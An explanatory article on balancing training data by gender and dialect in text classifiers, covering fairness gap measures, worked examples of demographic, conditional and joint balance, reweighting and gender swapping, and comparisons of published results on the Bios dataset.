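# Balancing training data across gender and race in text classifiers: how it works and when it fails

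## Text classifiers, protected attributes and fairness gaps

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. A social media platform might use one to flag hateful posts, a company to sort customer comments into happy and unhappy, and a recruiter to identify a person's profession from an online biography. Classifiers often treat texts differently according to a protected attribute, which is a trait, such as gender or race, that should not make anyone fare worse. For example, a moderation system may flag harmless posts by Black authors more often than harmless posts by white authors. Balanced training is one remedy. It changes the training data, rather than the program, so that the groups count equally in some stated sense. Judging whether it works requires a measure of unequal treatment, and the usual measures can give contradictory results.

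Hate speech, sentiment and profession classification recur throughout the research. Hate-speech datasets mostly consist of tweets that people have labelled. For sentiment, *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) uses a dataset called Moji, where the label comes from an emoji in the tweet. The classifier doesn't see the emoji and has to predict the sentiment from the words. For professions, the paper uses Bios, a collection of web biographies in 28 occupations that goes back to *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019).

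### How a classifier learns

A text classifier learns its rules from texts that a developer has collected and labeled with the right answers. Software first turns each text into a list of numbers. These can be as simple as weighted counts of words and short phrases. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) used up to 10,000 of these per dataset in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. The numbers can also come from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Han and colleagues took 768 numbers per biography from one such model, BERT. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as 0.8 that a tweet is hateful. Neural networks stack many such steps. If the probability passes a threshold, often one half, the classifier labels the tweet hateful.

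A classifier learns by adjusting its weights in many small steps to lower its average loss on the training set. The loss measures how bad each prediction is, and a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

The word "average" matters a good deal here. Han and colleagues write the average loss as a sum over cells, with one cell for every combination of label $y$ and group $g$:

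$$\text{average loss}=\sum_{\text{cells }(y,g)} s_{yg}\,L_{yg}$$

Here $s_{yg}$ is the share of all training texts that have label $y$ and come from group $g$, and $L_{yg}$ is the average loss on those texts. Each cell counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training texts come from one group and 100 from another. Cutting the larger group's average loss by 0.01 then lowers the total loss as much as cutting the smaller group's by 0.09. When lowering one group's loss raises the other's, training usually favors the larger group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the result "representation disparity", meaning high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority, and cites examples in speech recognition, language identification and part-of-speech tagging.

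A group's small share of the training data would do little harm if both groups wrote alike. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness, extra data from one group would benefit both equally if the groups were the same in every way relevant to the task. When the groups write differently, patterns that work for the majority may not work for the minority.

A classifier can also treat groups unequally when no group is small. If most of the training texts from one group are labeled "hateful", that group's ordinary phrases help predict the label. Training gives these phrases weight because doing so lowers the average loss, and the classifier then becomes more likely to label harmless texts containing them as hateful.

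### Who wrote the text and who is in it

"Racial bias" in a classifier can concern the people a text mentions or the people who wrote it, whether or not they mention anyone. In an earlier audit recounted by Davidson and colleagues, Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements that mentioned a group, such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" had appeared in the training data largely as an insult. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and complained that loose terminology hides the difference between these two meanings.

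*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates author bias with two short texts that differ in little more than dialect. In both, the writer can't wait to visit a friend's new home and promises to be a great guest, but one writes "Yes, I going to be" and the other "Yup, I goin to be". The sentiment classifier labelled the first text positive and the second negative, apparently because of "yup" and "goin", which are more common among African American authors and have nothing to do with mood.

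A developer can address mention bias by swapping identity terms in the training texts, such as "he" for "she" or one religion's name for another's, which produces matching examples cheaply. Liu and colleagues note that this does not reduce author bias, because the text contains no identity term to swap. The remaining options are to collect more texts from underrepresented authors, which is expensive, or to change the weight given to existing texts in training.

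Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, distinguish between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. Strictly, the gender labels in Bios describe the person spoken about. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) explains that the dataset's makers had no self-reported gender, so they took the labels from the pronouns in the biographies. Someone other than the person described may have written the text. Still, the prediction affects the person described, and researchers routinely treat Bios alongside datasets about authors. The discussion from here on is mainly about author bias, but it includes Bios for these two reasons.

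Researchers usually use dialect as a stand-in for race. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar, and its rules are as regular as those of Standard American English (SAE), the variety it is usually compared with. For instance, "She be working" means that she works habitually, not that she is working at this moment. Davidson and colleagues stress that not all African Americans use AAE and not everyone who uses it is African American. Sorting a dataset by dialect, which software usually infers from the text, therefore sorts it only roughly by race.

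### Measuring unequal treatment

Let $Y=1$ mean that a text truly has the label in question, let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the classifier gives it that label, and let $G$ be the group, either $a$ or $b$.

The parity gap compares how often the classifier gives the label at all, right or wrong:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)$$

Davidson and colleagues measured parity gaps by training classifiers on five Twitter datasets and running each on tweets by users whose language was typical of Black or of white Americans. One classifier marked 17% of the tweets in the first group as offensive, compared with 6.5% in the second. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, and parity gaps are appealing largely because they can be measured without such labels. But a gap could come from a biased classifier or a real difference in the tweets, and the researchers say they could not rule out a real difference.

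The true-positive gap looks only at texts that deserve the label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=b)$$

In Bios, the gap for surgeons is the difference between the share of male surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons and the share of female surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that these gaps follow existing gender imbalances in the occupations, so a classifier can make the imbalances worse. In an invented example, 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and the classifier recognises three quarters of the men but only half of the women. It finds 60 men and 10 women, so a recruiter who relies on it sees a profession that is 14% female instead of 20%. Bios has 28 professions and therefore 28 such gaps. Han and colleagues combine them into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Their classifier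 trained without any balancing had a gap of 16 percentage points on Bios and 31 on Moji, where the gap is between AAE and SAE tweets.

The false-positive gap looks at the texts that do not deserve the label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,G=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,G=b)$$

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named two fairness conditions. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity when its true-positive gap is zero, and equalised odds when its true-positive and false-positive gaps are both zero.

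Which gap matters most depends on whether the label benefits or penalizes the person who receives it. Hardt and colleagues had desirable outcomes in mind, such as a loan or a place at college, where the injustice is denying the outcome to someone who deserves it. A hate-speech flag is a penalty, so authors are harmed when the classifier flags harmless posts, and the true-positive gap doesn't measure those errors. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes the same point about a program that picks employees to fire. Equal opportunity is the wrong test there because the serious error is a false positive, which means firing someone who works well.

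### Two groups of 100 texts

In this invented example, a hate-speech classifier labels 100 texts from each of two groups of authors, A and B. Of these, 40 texts in group A and 20 in group B are truly hateful.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful, flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Hateful, missed | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9 | 24 |
| Harmless, passed | 51 | 56 |
| Flagged in total | 39 | 39 |

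The classifier flags 39 of 100 texts in each group, so the parity gap is zero. The true-positive gap is also zero, because the classifier catches 75% of hateful texts in both groups (30 of 40 in group A and 15 of 20 in group B). But it wrongly flags 15% of harmless texts in group A (9 of 60) and 30% in group B (24 of 80), a difference that someone checking only the first two measures would miss.

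Hardt and colleagues object to parity because it allows careful decisions in one group and careless ones in the other, as long as the selection rates match. They add that this can happen unintentionally when a group has little training data. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) construct a similar example from mortgage applications, in which two groups have identical selection rates but false-positive rates of 10% and 26%. They are concerned because some official frameworks, including one from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, rely on a test that amounts to parity.

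In this example, a classifier can close any two of the gaps in flag rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, but the third then remains. If a better classifier lowers group B's false-positive rate to 15%, it wrongly flags 12 texts there instead of 24, and equalised odds holds. But it then flags 27 texts in group B and 39 in group A, a parity gap of 12 points. A classifier could instead keep parity and equal false-positive rates but have unequal true-positive rates. If it flags 30 texts in each group, including 15% of the harmless ones, it catches 21 of the 40 hateful texts in group A (53%) and 18 of the 20 in group B (90%).

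A little algebra shows why. Write $p_a$ and $p_b$ for the base rates, the shares of each group's texts that truly have the label (0.4 and 0.2 above). The flagged texts in a group are the hateful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=p_a\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If equalised odds holds, they are the same in both groups, and subtracting the corresponding line for group $b$ leaves

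$$\text{parity gap}=(p_a-p_b)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

In the repaired example, this product is 0.2 × 0.6, which gives the 12 points found above. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier flags hateful and harmless texts at the same rate. In the second case the classifier is useless, because it flags everything, nothing, or texts picked at random.

Even a perfect classifier has a parity gap when the groups' base rates differ. With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, it flags 40 of 100 texts in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, so the parity gap is the full 20 points. Under equalised odds, the gap widens as the classifier improves. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) sets out the well-known exception for perfect predictors, which applies to a different conflict, between equalised odds and calibration (roughly, the requirement that a flag be right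 equally often in each group).

The conflict is small when the base rates are close. The proof also requires a label with only two values. *Classification* notes that the result fails when there are more, so it does not carry over directly to 28 professions. In practice, "truly hateful" means that human annotators labeled the text hateful. If they judged one group's texts more harshly, that mistake distorts both the base rates and the error rates.

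### From unequal data to equal data

Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that the make-up of the training data can produce these gaps. They built training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts and equal numbers of texts from each of two groups, but with four positive texts to every negative one in the first group and the reverse in the second. For sentiment, the groups were white and Black authors on Twitter, and the positive label was "happy". The resulting classifier labelled 63% of the white authors' test tweets happy and 30% of the Black authors'. It missed 21% of the happy tweets by white authors and 63% of those by Black authors. A gap also appeared between men and women when the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. With labels skewed towards men, the false-positive rate was 24% for men and 12% for women.

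If unequal data causes unequal treatment, balancing the data might remove it. When the researchers moved the ratio back towards one to one, the parity gap shrank on every task they plotted. This is encouraging, but they had introduced the imbalance themselves and knew exactly what to remove. Developers who work with tweets and biographies from the web seldom know where the imbalance lies or whether the labels are sound. In the experiment, both groups had supplied the same number of texts throughout, so equal numbers alone had not prevented the gap.

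## Four meanings of a balanced training set

A training set with equal numbers of texts from each group is balanced in only one of several senses. Han and colleagues took three senses from earlier research and added a fourth. They define each sense by the weight it gives in training to the loss $L_{yg}$ on each cell of texts with label $y$ and group $g$. Without balancing, a cell's weight is its share of the texts, $n_{yg}/n$, where $n_{yg}$ is the number of texts in the cell and $n$ is the total. In the formulas below, $n_y$ is the number of texts with label $y$, $n_g$ is the number from group $g$, and $|Y|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of labels and groups.

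An invented set of 1,000 tweets, all assumed for now to be correctly labeled, illustrates the differences. It contains 200 AAE tweets (160 offensive, 40 neutral) and 800 SAE tweets (240 offensive, 560 neutral). The offensive rate is 80% for AAE, 30% for SAE and 40% overall. A word that only marks a tweet as AAE therefore raises the odds of the offensive label from 2:3 to 4:1, and a classifier will learn that association. The easiest way to change this is down-sampling, which discards randomly chosen tweets from the larger dialect-label groups.

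### Demographic balance

Demographic balance gives each group the same total weight, whatever its labels:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_y\sum_g \frac{n_{yg}}{n_g}\,L_{yg}$$

With down-sampling, a developer keeps all 200 AAE tweets and a random 200 of the SAE tweets, about 60 of them offensive and 140 neutral, for a total of 400. AAE tweets now make up half of the data instead of a fifth, so mistakes on them count more in training. This helps with the problem that Hashimoto and colleagues described, where a small group has little effect on the average loss.

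But the offensive rates are still 80% and 30%. The random draw selects offensive and neutral SAE tweets at the same rate, so the mix within SAE stays the same and dialect predicts the label as well as it did before. Moji, the sentiment dataset, has the same problem. Its 100,000 training tweets are demographically balanced, half AAE and half SAE, but 80% of the AAE tweets are happy and 80% of the SAE tweets are sad.

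Balancing one variable can unbalance another. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) works out a case in which a developer balances only the labels. Scaled to 1,000 texts, the dataset starts with 500 texts from each group. All 250 positive texts come from group A, as do 250 of the 750 negative texts. If the developer discards negative texts at random until 250 remain, about 83 of those will come from group A. Together with the 250 positive texts, they make up two thirds of the new set.

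### Conditional balance

Conditional balance requires equal weight for the groups within each label:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_y \frac{n_y}{n}\sum_g L_{yg}$$

Each label keeps its share of the total, and the groups split that share evenly. In the example, offensive tweets keep 40% of the weight, or 20% for each dialect, and neutral tweets keep 60%, or 30% for each. With down-sampling, a developer keeps 160 of the 240 offensive SAE tweets and 40 of the 560 neutral ones. Again 400 tweets remain, but both dialects now have the same offensive rate, so a word that only marks dialect no longer helps predict the label.

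However, the common rate is now 80%. The formula would have kept it at 40%, but down-sampling discards nearly all the neutral SAE tweets to match the few neutral AAE tweets. A classifier trained on this data would probably flag too many tweets in both dialects. To get back to 40%, the developer would also have to discard offensive tweets until only about 27 per dialect remained, which would leave 134 tweets in total, including the neutral ones.

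Han and colleagues trace conditional balance to image recognition. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) discarded photographs until neither men nor women outnumbered the other by more than a set ratio within any label. They tried ratios of three, two and one. A developer can use a ratio above one to balance the data only partly. A ratio of three would remove 440 neutral SAE tweets from the 1,000 and keep the other 560. Of the tweets kept, 67% of those in SAE would be offensive, compared with 80% of the rest.

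The procedure gets harder when one item has several labels. A photograph may show both a plate and a bicycle, and discarding it to balance the plates also changes the count for bicycles. Wang and colleagues therefore went through the objects one at a time, repeating the process until every object met the limit. On COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, the strictest ratio cut the training set from 22,826 images to 6,156. A tweet labelled both hateful and threatening would raise the same difficulty.

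Wang and colleagues also point out that developers can balance a dataset only on attributes that someone has labelled. Suppose a dataset has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking, but the cooking pictures often include unlabelled children. A model may then learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict "cooking" for too many pictures of women.

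### Joint balance

Joint balance makes every cell count the same:

$$\frac{1}{|G|\,|Y|}\sum_y\sum_g L_{yg}$$

Each of the four cells in the example gets a quarter of the weight. Down-sampling cuts every cell to the size of the smallest, which leaves 40 tweets in each and 160 in total. The offensive rate is then 50% in both dialects.

Joint balance is conditional balance with the added requirement that all labels be equally common. In Moji, happy and sad tweets are already equally common, so the two kinds of balance coincide. They differ greatly in Bios, where 28 professions and two genders make 56 cells and joint balance gives the rarest cell as much weight as the most common one. Han and colleagues started with 257,000 training biographies. Down-sampling left 237,000 for demographic balance, 37,000 for conditional balance and only 5,000 for joint balance, which implies that the rarest combination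 of profession and gender had only about 90 biographies.

### Balancing only the advantaged label

The objective that Han and colleagues added is meant to close the true-positive gap. It balances the groups only within the advantaged label, the one that benefits whoever receives it, and leaves the other label alone. With $T$ for the advantaged label and $F$ for the other, it is

$$\frac{n_T}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g L_{Tg}+\sum_g \frac{n_{Fg}}{n}\,L_{Fg}$$

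For a classifier that detects offensive tweets, the advantaged label is "neutral", because tweets with that label stay up. The true-positive rate for "neutral" is the share of neutral tweets that the classifier labels correctly. A gap between groups in that rate is the same size as the gap in the false-positive rate for "offensive".

Down-sampling this way keeps all 400 offensive tweets, plus 40 neutral tweets from each dialect, for a total of 480. The offensive rates are then 80% for AAE and 86% for SAE, so dialect still predicts the label slightly, but SAE now has the higher rate. If the developer mistakenly treated "offensive" as the advantaged label, 920 tweets would remain, with offensive rates of 80% for AAE and 22% for SAE, a wider gap than in the original data.

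| Down-sampled for | AAE offensive | AAE neutral | SAE offensive | SAE neutral | Total | Offensive rate, AAE / SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 160 | 40 | 240 | 560 | 1,000 | 80% / 30% |
| Demographic balance | 160 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 400 | 80% / 30% |
| Conditional balance | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 400 | 80% / 80% |
| Joint balance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 50% / 50% |
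| Equal opportunity, "neutral" advantaged | 160 | 40 | 240 | 40 | 480 | 80% / 86% |

With many labels, the equal-opportunity objective turns into conditional balance. Bios has no single advantaged profession: a surgeon benefits when the classifier recognises her as a surgeon, and a nurse when it recognises him as a nurse. Han and colleagues therefore treat each profession in turn as the advantaged label. Every cell then gets the treatment that only the $T$ cells got before, which is to multiply its share of the data by $n_y/(|G|\,n_{yg})$:

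$$\sum_y\sum_g \frac{n_{yg}}{n}\cdot\frac{n_y}{|G|\,n_{yg}}\,L_{yg}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_y\frac{n_y}{n}\sum_g L_{yg}$$

The $n_{yg}$ cancels, and the right-hand side is the formula for conditional balance. The same holds for two labels if the developer wants the classifier to recognise both correctly, as equalised odds requires.

Han and colleagues use the loss to explain why balancing should close a gap in true-positive rates. They treat the average loss on neutral AAE tweets as an estimate of the negative logarithm of the true-positive rate for those tweets, so lowering the loss should raise the rate.

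The estimate is rough because the true-positive rate depends only on how many tweets pass the threshold, while the loss also depends on how far each tweet is above or below it. If the classifier gives two neutral tweets probabilities of 0.6 each, it recognises both, and the average loss is 0.51. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.4, it recognises only one, but the average loss is slightly lower, at 0.48.

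A more serious weakness, I think, is that the formula adds the two groups' losses together without requiring them to be equal.

 If AAE tweets are harder for the classifier, the lowest total may still leave them with the higher loss. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, address this by adding a penalty for the difference itself:

$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_y\sum_g\left|L_{yg}-L_y\right|$$

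$L_y$ is the average loss on all texts with label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With two groups, the penalty raises the weight of the group with the higher current loss within a label and lowers the other group's weight by the same amount. Shen and colleagues also describe FairBatch, an earlier method that keeps measuring the gap during training and draws more texts from the cells where the classifier is doing badly. Both methods depend on the classifier's errors, whereas balancing depends only on the counts in the training set, which a developer can calculate before training.

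### Discarding, copying or reweighting texts

Down-sampling works with any learning program and shortens training, but it throws away data that someone paid to label. Up-sampling instead copies texts from the smaller cells. For conditional balance in the example, the developer would copy offensive AAE tweets until there were 240 and neutral ones until there were 560. Each of the 40 original neutral AAE tweets would then appear 14 times, and the set would grow to 1,600 tweets.

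Reweighting keeps each text once and multiplies its loss by a weight, which is the target share of the text's cell divided by the cell's actual share. Neutral AAE tweets make up 4% of the example and should make up 30% under conditional balance, so their weight is 7.5.

These procedures can produce different training sets even when the developer wants the same kind of balance. For conditional balance, down-sampling gives both dialects an offensive rate of 80%, up-sampling gives both 30%, and reweighting by the formula gives both 40%. All three sets are balanced, but the classifier would learn a very different rate of offensive tweets from each.

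When the target shares are the same, giving a text a weight of 3 has the same effect on the average loss as including three copies of it. Training can still go differently because it uses small random batches, and a few heavily weighted texts cause occasional large steps. Schrouff and colleagues note that the choice of procedure can affect the results.

Neither copying nor reweighting adds information. The example still has only 40 distinct neutral AAE tweets, but under conditional balance they carry 30% of the total weight. Each counts as much as 14 neutral SAE tweets, so a wrong label on one does 14 times as much harm as a wrong label on a neutral SAE tweet.

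### Weights that separate label from group

A widely available set of weights aims at a slightly different target:

$$w(y,g)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(G=g)}{P(Y=y,\,G=g)}$$

The top line is the share that a cell would have if label and group were unrelated, and the bottom line is its actual share. In the example, the weights are:

- offensive AAE tweets: 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.16 = 0.5
- neutral AAE tweets: 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.04 = 3
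- offensive SAE tweets: 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.24 = 1.33
- neutral SAE tweets: 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.56 = 0.86

The cells then carry the weight of 80, 120, 320 and 480 tweets. The offensive rate is 40% in both dialects, AAE still has a fifth of the total weight, and the overall offensive rate is unchanged.

These weights only break the link between label and group, so strictly speaking they don't achieve any of the four kinds of balance. Within the offensive label, SAE tweets still count four times as much as AAE tweets. Conditional balance also makes the groups equal in size, and joint balance makes the labels equally common as well. Offensive AAE tweets get a weight of 0.5 here but 1.25 under conditional balance, which also has to make up for the small number of AAE tweets. The terms are easy to confuse because Schrouff and colleagues use "joint balancing" for the weights above, while Han and colleagues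 use "joint balance" for equal cells.

The usual reference for these weights is Kamiran and Calders (2012), *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They credit the idea to a 2009 workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men were accepted but only two of the five women, a difference of 40 percentage points. Accepted women get a weight of 1.5, rejected women 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and rejected men 2, which makes the weighted acceptance rate 60% for both sexes.

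Kamiran and Calders wanted to reduce the parity gap, partly because they were thinking of data that recorded discriminatory past decisions. They reasoned that training a classifier on data without a gap would probably reduce the gap in its predictions. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, and they tested it on data they had left unbalanced.

Kamiran and Calders compared the weights with a method called "massaging", which changes labels. In the tweet example, it would relabel 80 offensive AAE tweets as neutral and 80 neutral SAE tweets as offensive, starting with those a preliminary classifier was least sure about. The counts would then be 80, 120, 320 and 480, the same as with the weights. But 160 tweets would have a label that no annotator gave them, which is why they call the method intrusive.

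For learning programs that cannot handle weights, they offer a version that draws tweets from each cell, with repeats, until the cell reaches its target size. The resulting sample has fewer offensive AAE tweets and neutral SAE tweets, and more neutral AAE tweets and offensive SAE tweets. The draw can be purely random, or it can copy and remove borderline cases first, on the theory that discrimination most likely affected the close decisions.

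The technique has since become a standard tool. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes it under the name "Reweighing" and cites the 2012 paper. However, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public software projects that used such toolkits and found that methods applied during training were more common than methods that change the data, such as this one.

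### Writing or gathering new texts

A developer with too few texts in some cell can also make new ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, did this for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In their training corpus, more than 80% of the entities mentioned with a gendered pronoun were male. They made a copy of the corpus with the genders reversed and trained on both versions.

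First, software replaced names with codes, so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house" without leaving a man's name behind. Crowd workers then rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and the researchers used the edits to extract substitution rules, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so the program used the word's part of speech to choose between them.

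Han and colleagues classify gender swapping as demographic balance, but it also achieves conditional balance when each copy keeps its original label. Suppose 60 of 100 tweets mentioning women and 10 of 100 tweets mentioning men are labelled sexist. After swapping, each gender has 200 tweets, 70 of them labelled sexist. Each label now has the same number of tweets for both genders, and the developer hasn't discarded any.

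Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied the same word pairs to abusive tweets. They started from a classifier that labeled "You are a good woman" sexist, apparently because of the word "woman". Swapping puts "man" in the same contexts with the same labels, so neither word predicts the label any longer.

The weak point is the assumption that the label stays correct after the swap. A sexist remark about women may make no sense as a sexist remark about men, yet the copy is still labeled "sexist". Some copies are simply nonsense. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth".

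Gathering real texts avoids that problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly a tenth of the comments were toxic, well over half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. The researchers checked 51 identity terms for similar imbalances and added harmless texts containing the terms with the largest imbalances, until each term's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. Kamiran and Calders reach the same target with weights.

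The 4,620 new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 by hand and found that 99.5% were. They also matched texts by length, because toxic comments tend to be short, and a classifier might otherwise have learned that "gay" is harmless only in long passages. For comparison, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random article texts, to separate the effect of balancing from that of having more data.

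Both methods depend on a short list of words that identify the group, and dialect has no such list. A dictionary could turn "goin" into "going", but much of the difference between AAE and SAE lies in grammar. Replacing "be" with "is" in "She be working" produces grammatical SAE but loses the habitual meaning. When converting SAE to AAE, "is" may become "be", stay "is" or disappear. A person or language model would have to rewrite whole sentences, and the developer would then have to check that AAE speakers write that way and that the old label still fits. Han and colleagues note that gender-swapping is "not directly applicable" to their tasks, one of which is Moji.

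Gathering more AAE tweets is possible in principle. In the 1,000-tweet example, adding about 333 neutral AAE tweets would lower the AAE offensive rate from 80% to the SAE rate of 30%. But the Wikipedia articles that Dixon and colleagues used are written in SAE, so people would have to find and label the new tweets.

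## What balancing by gender achieves

Han and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on Bios, the collection of web biographies, balancing the data in different ways. Balancing men and women within each profession cut the true-positive gap roughly in half, while balancing only the total numbers of men and women barely changed it.

### The Bios experiment

The researchers gathered 396,000 biographies and split them at random, with about 257,000 for training, a tenth of the total for choosing settings and a quarter for testing. Without changing the language model BERT, they trained a small neural network on top of it to choose among 28 professions. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The gap in the table is their single figure for all 28 professions, in percentage points. With this many labels, their equal-opportunity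 objective is the same as conditional balance.

| Kind of balance | Procedure | Training texts | Accuracy (%) | True-positive gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Demographic | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Demographic | Down-sampling | 237,000 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Joint | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| Joint | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
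| Equal opportunity | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Equal opportunity | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |

Demographic balance failed because it had little to correct. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) reports 182,102 women and 211,321 men in a nearly identical copy of the dataset. Women are already 46% of the total, so demographic balance weights each woman's biography by 1.08 and each man's by 0.93.

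The gender split is very different within professions, where 91% of the nurses but only 15% of the surgeons are women. Among the women, nurses outnumber surgeons by almost nine to one, while among the men, surgeons outnumber nurses by more than six to one. Anything in a biography that reveals gender therefore helps the classifier tell a nurse from a surgeon. Giving every woman's biography the same extra weight doesn't change the nine-to-one ratio. It also makes the imbalance among nurses slightly worse, because men's share of the profession's weight drops from 9% to 8%.

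Conditional balance gives each male nurse a weight of about 5.5 and each female nurse 0.55. The total weight of nurses is then 1.4 times that of surgeons among both men and women, so gender no longer helps to separate the two professions.

Joint balance removes the same link but also gives every profession equal weight, which changes this dataset a lot. The dataset has 136 female rappers and 64,820 male professors, so one female rapper's biography counts as much in training as those of 477 male professors. Professors make up 30% of both the full dataset and the test set but get less than 4% of the weight in training. A classifier that has learned to treat professors as rare will miss many of them, which probably explains much of the fall in accuracy from 82.3% to 74.7%.

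### Comparing like with like

Han and colleagues' main comparison uses a different procedure for each objective. It compares joint balance with reweighting (74.7% accuracy, gap 7.4) to equal opportunity with down-sampling (79.4%, gap 9.7), and they conclude that their new objective, equal opportunity, offers the best trade-off. The full results, later in the paper, are less favorable to it. With reweighting for both, equal opportunity is only one point more accurate than joint balance, and its gap is almost twice as large. With down-sampling for both, equal opportunity does much better, but joint balance then has only 5,000 biographies to learn from.

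The researchers also combine accuracy and gap into one score, the distance from the best value of each, where lower is better. The down-sampled equal-opportunity classifier scores 0.043. The reweighted one scores 0.107, worse than the 0.093 of the classifier with no balancing.

The balanced set could also have been larger than 37,000 texts. Going by the published counts, cutting the larger gender in each profession to the size of the smaller would keep about 190,000 training biographies. About 37,000 remain if the professions must also keep their original proportions, because every profession then has to shrink as much as the most lopsided one. Only 7% of dietitians are men, so balancing leaves about 15% of the dietitians' biographies, and every other profession has to be cut to 15% as well. Some of the lost accuracy may come from keeping these proportions.

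Reweighting avoids the problem, so its poor results are odd. Eshuijs and colleagues tried the same weights, also with frozen BERT features and five runs, and got 80.1% accuracy with a gap of 7.1. They note that their method is theoretically equivalent to the earlier one but don't explain why the results differ. My guess is that the training settings are responsible. The earlier experiment trained its reweighted classifiers with a learning rate one hundredth of the standard classifier's. The two teams also chose their final models differently. One took the model with the smallest gap above a minimum accuracy, and the other took the model with the best combination of accuracy and gap.

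A third experiment on Bios, by Shen and colleagues, averaged ten runs. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the gap.

| Method | Han and colleagues | Eshuijs and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 82.3 / 16.0 | 81.0 / 16.4 | 82.2 / 16.7 |
| Conditional balance, down-sampled | 79.4 / 9.7 | 79.2 / 8.4 | 78.5 / 9.2 |
| Conditional balance, reweighted | 75.7 / 13.9 | 80.1 / 7.1 | – |
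| Joint balance, reweighted | 74.7 / 7.4 | 72.1 / 6.1 | 76.2 / 8.6 |
| Adversarial training | 81.1 / 12.6 | 80.8 / 8.5 | 79.7 / 16.8 |
| Nullspace projection | 70.5 / 6.7 | 80.2 / 9.7 | 79.5 / 13.5 |

The down-sampling results agree well. For all three teams, down-sampling reduced the gap from 16 or 17 points to between 8 and 10, and lowered accuracy by two to four points. I trust that pattern more than any single row of the first table.

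### Methods that remove gender from the features

The last two rows show the main alternatives to balancing, which try to remove gender information from the classifier's internal representations. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts gender from these representations, and adjusts the classifier to make those predictions fail. Nullspace projection repeatedly trains a simple gender predictor on the representations and removes the directions that the predictor used.

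The results of adversarial training and nullspace projection vary a lot more between experiments. Adversarial training nearly halved the gap for one team but didn't reduce it for another. Nullspace projection lowered accuracy by almost 12 points in one experiment and by less than one in another. Both methods have extra settings to tune, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning produced better results for both in later work. So we can't tell from the table which approach is best.

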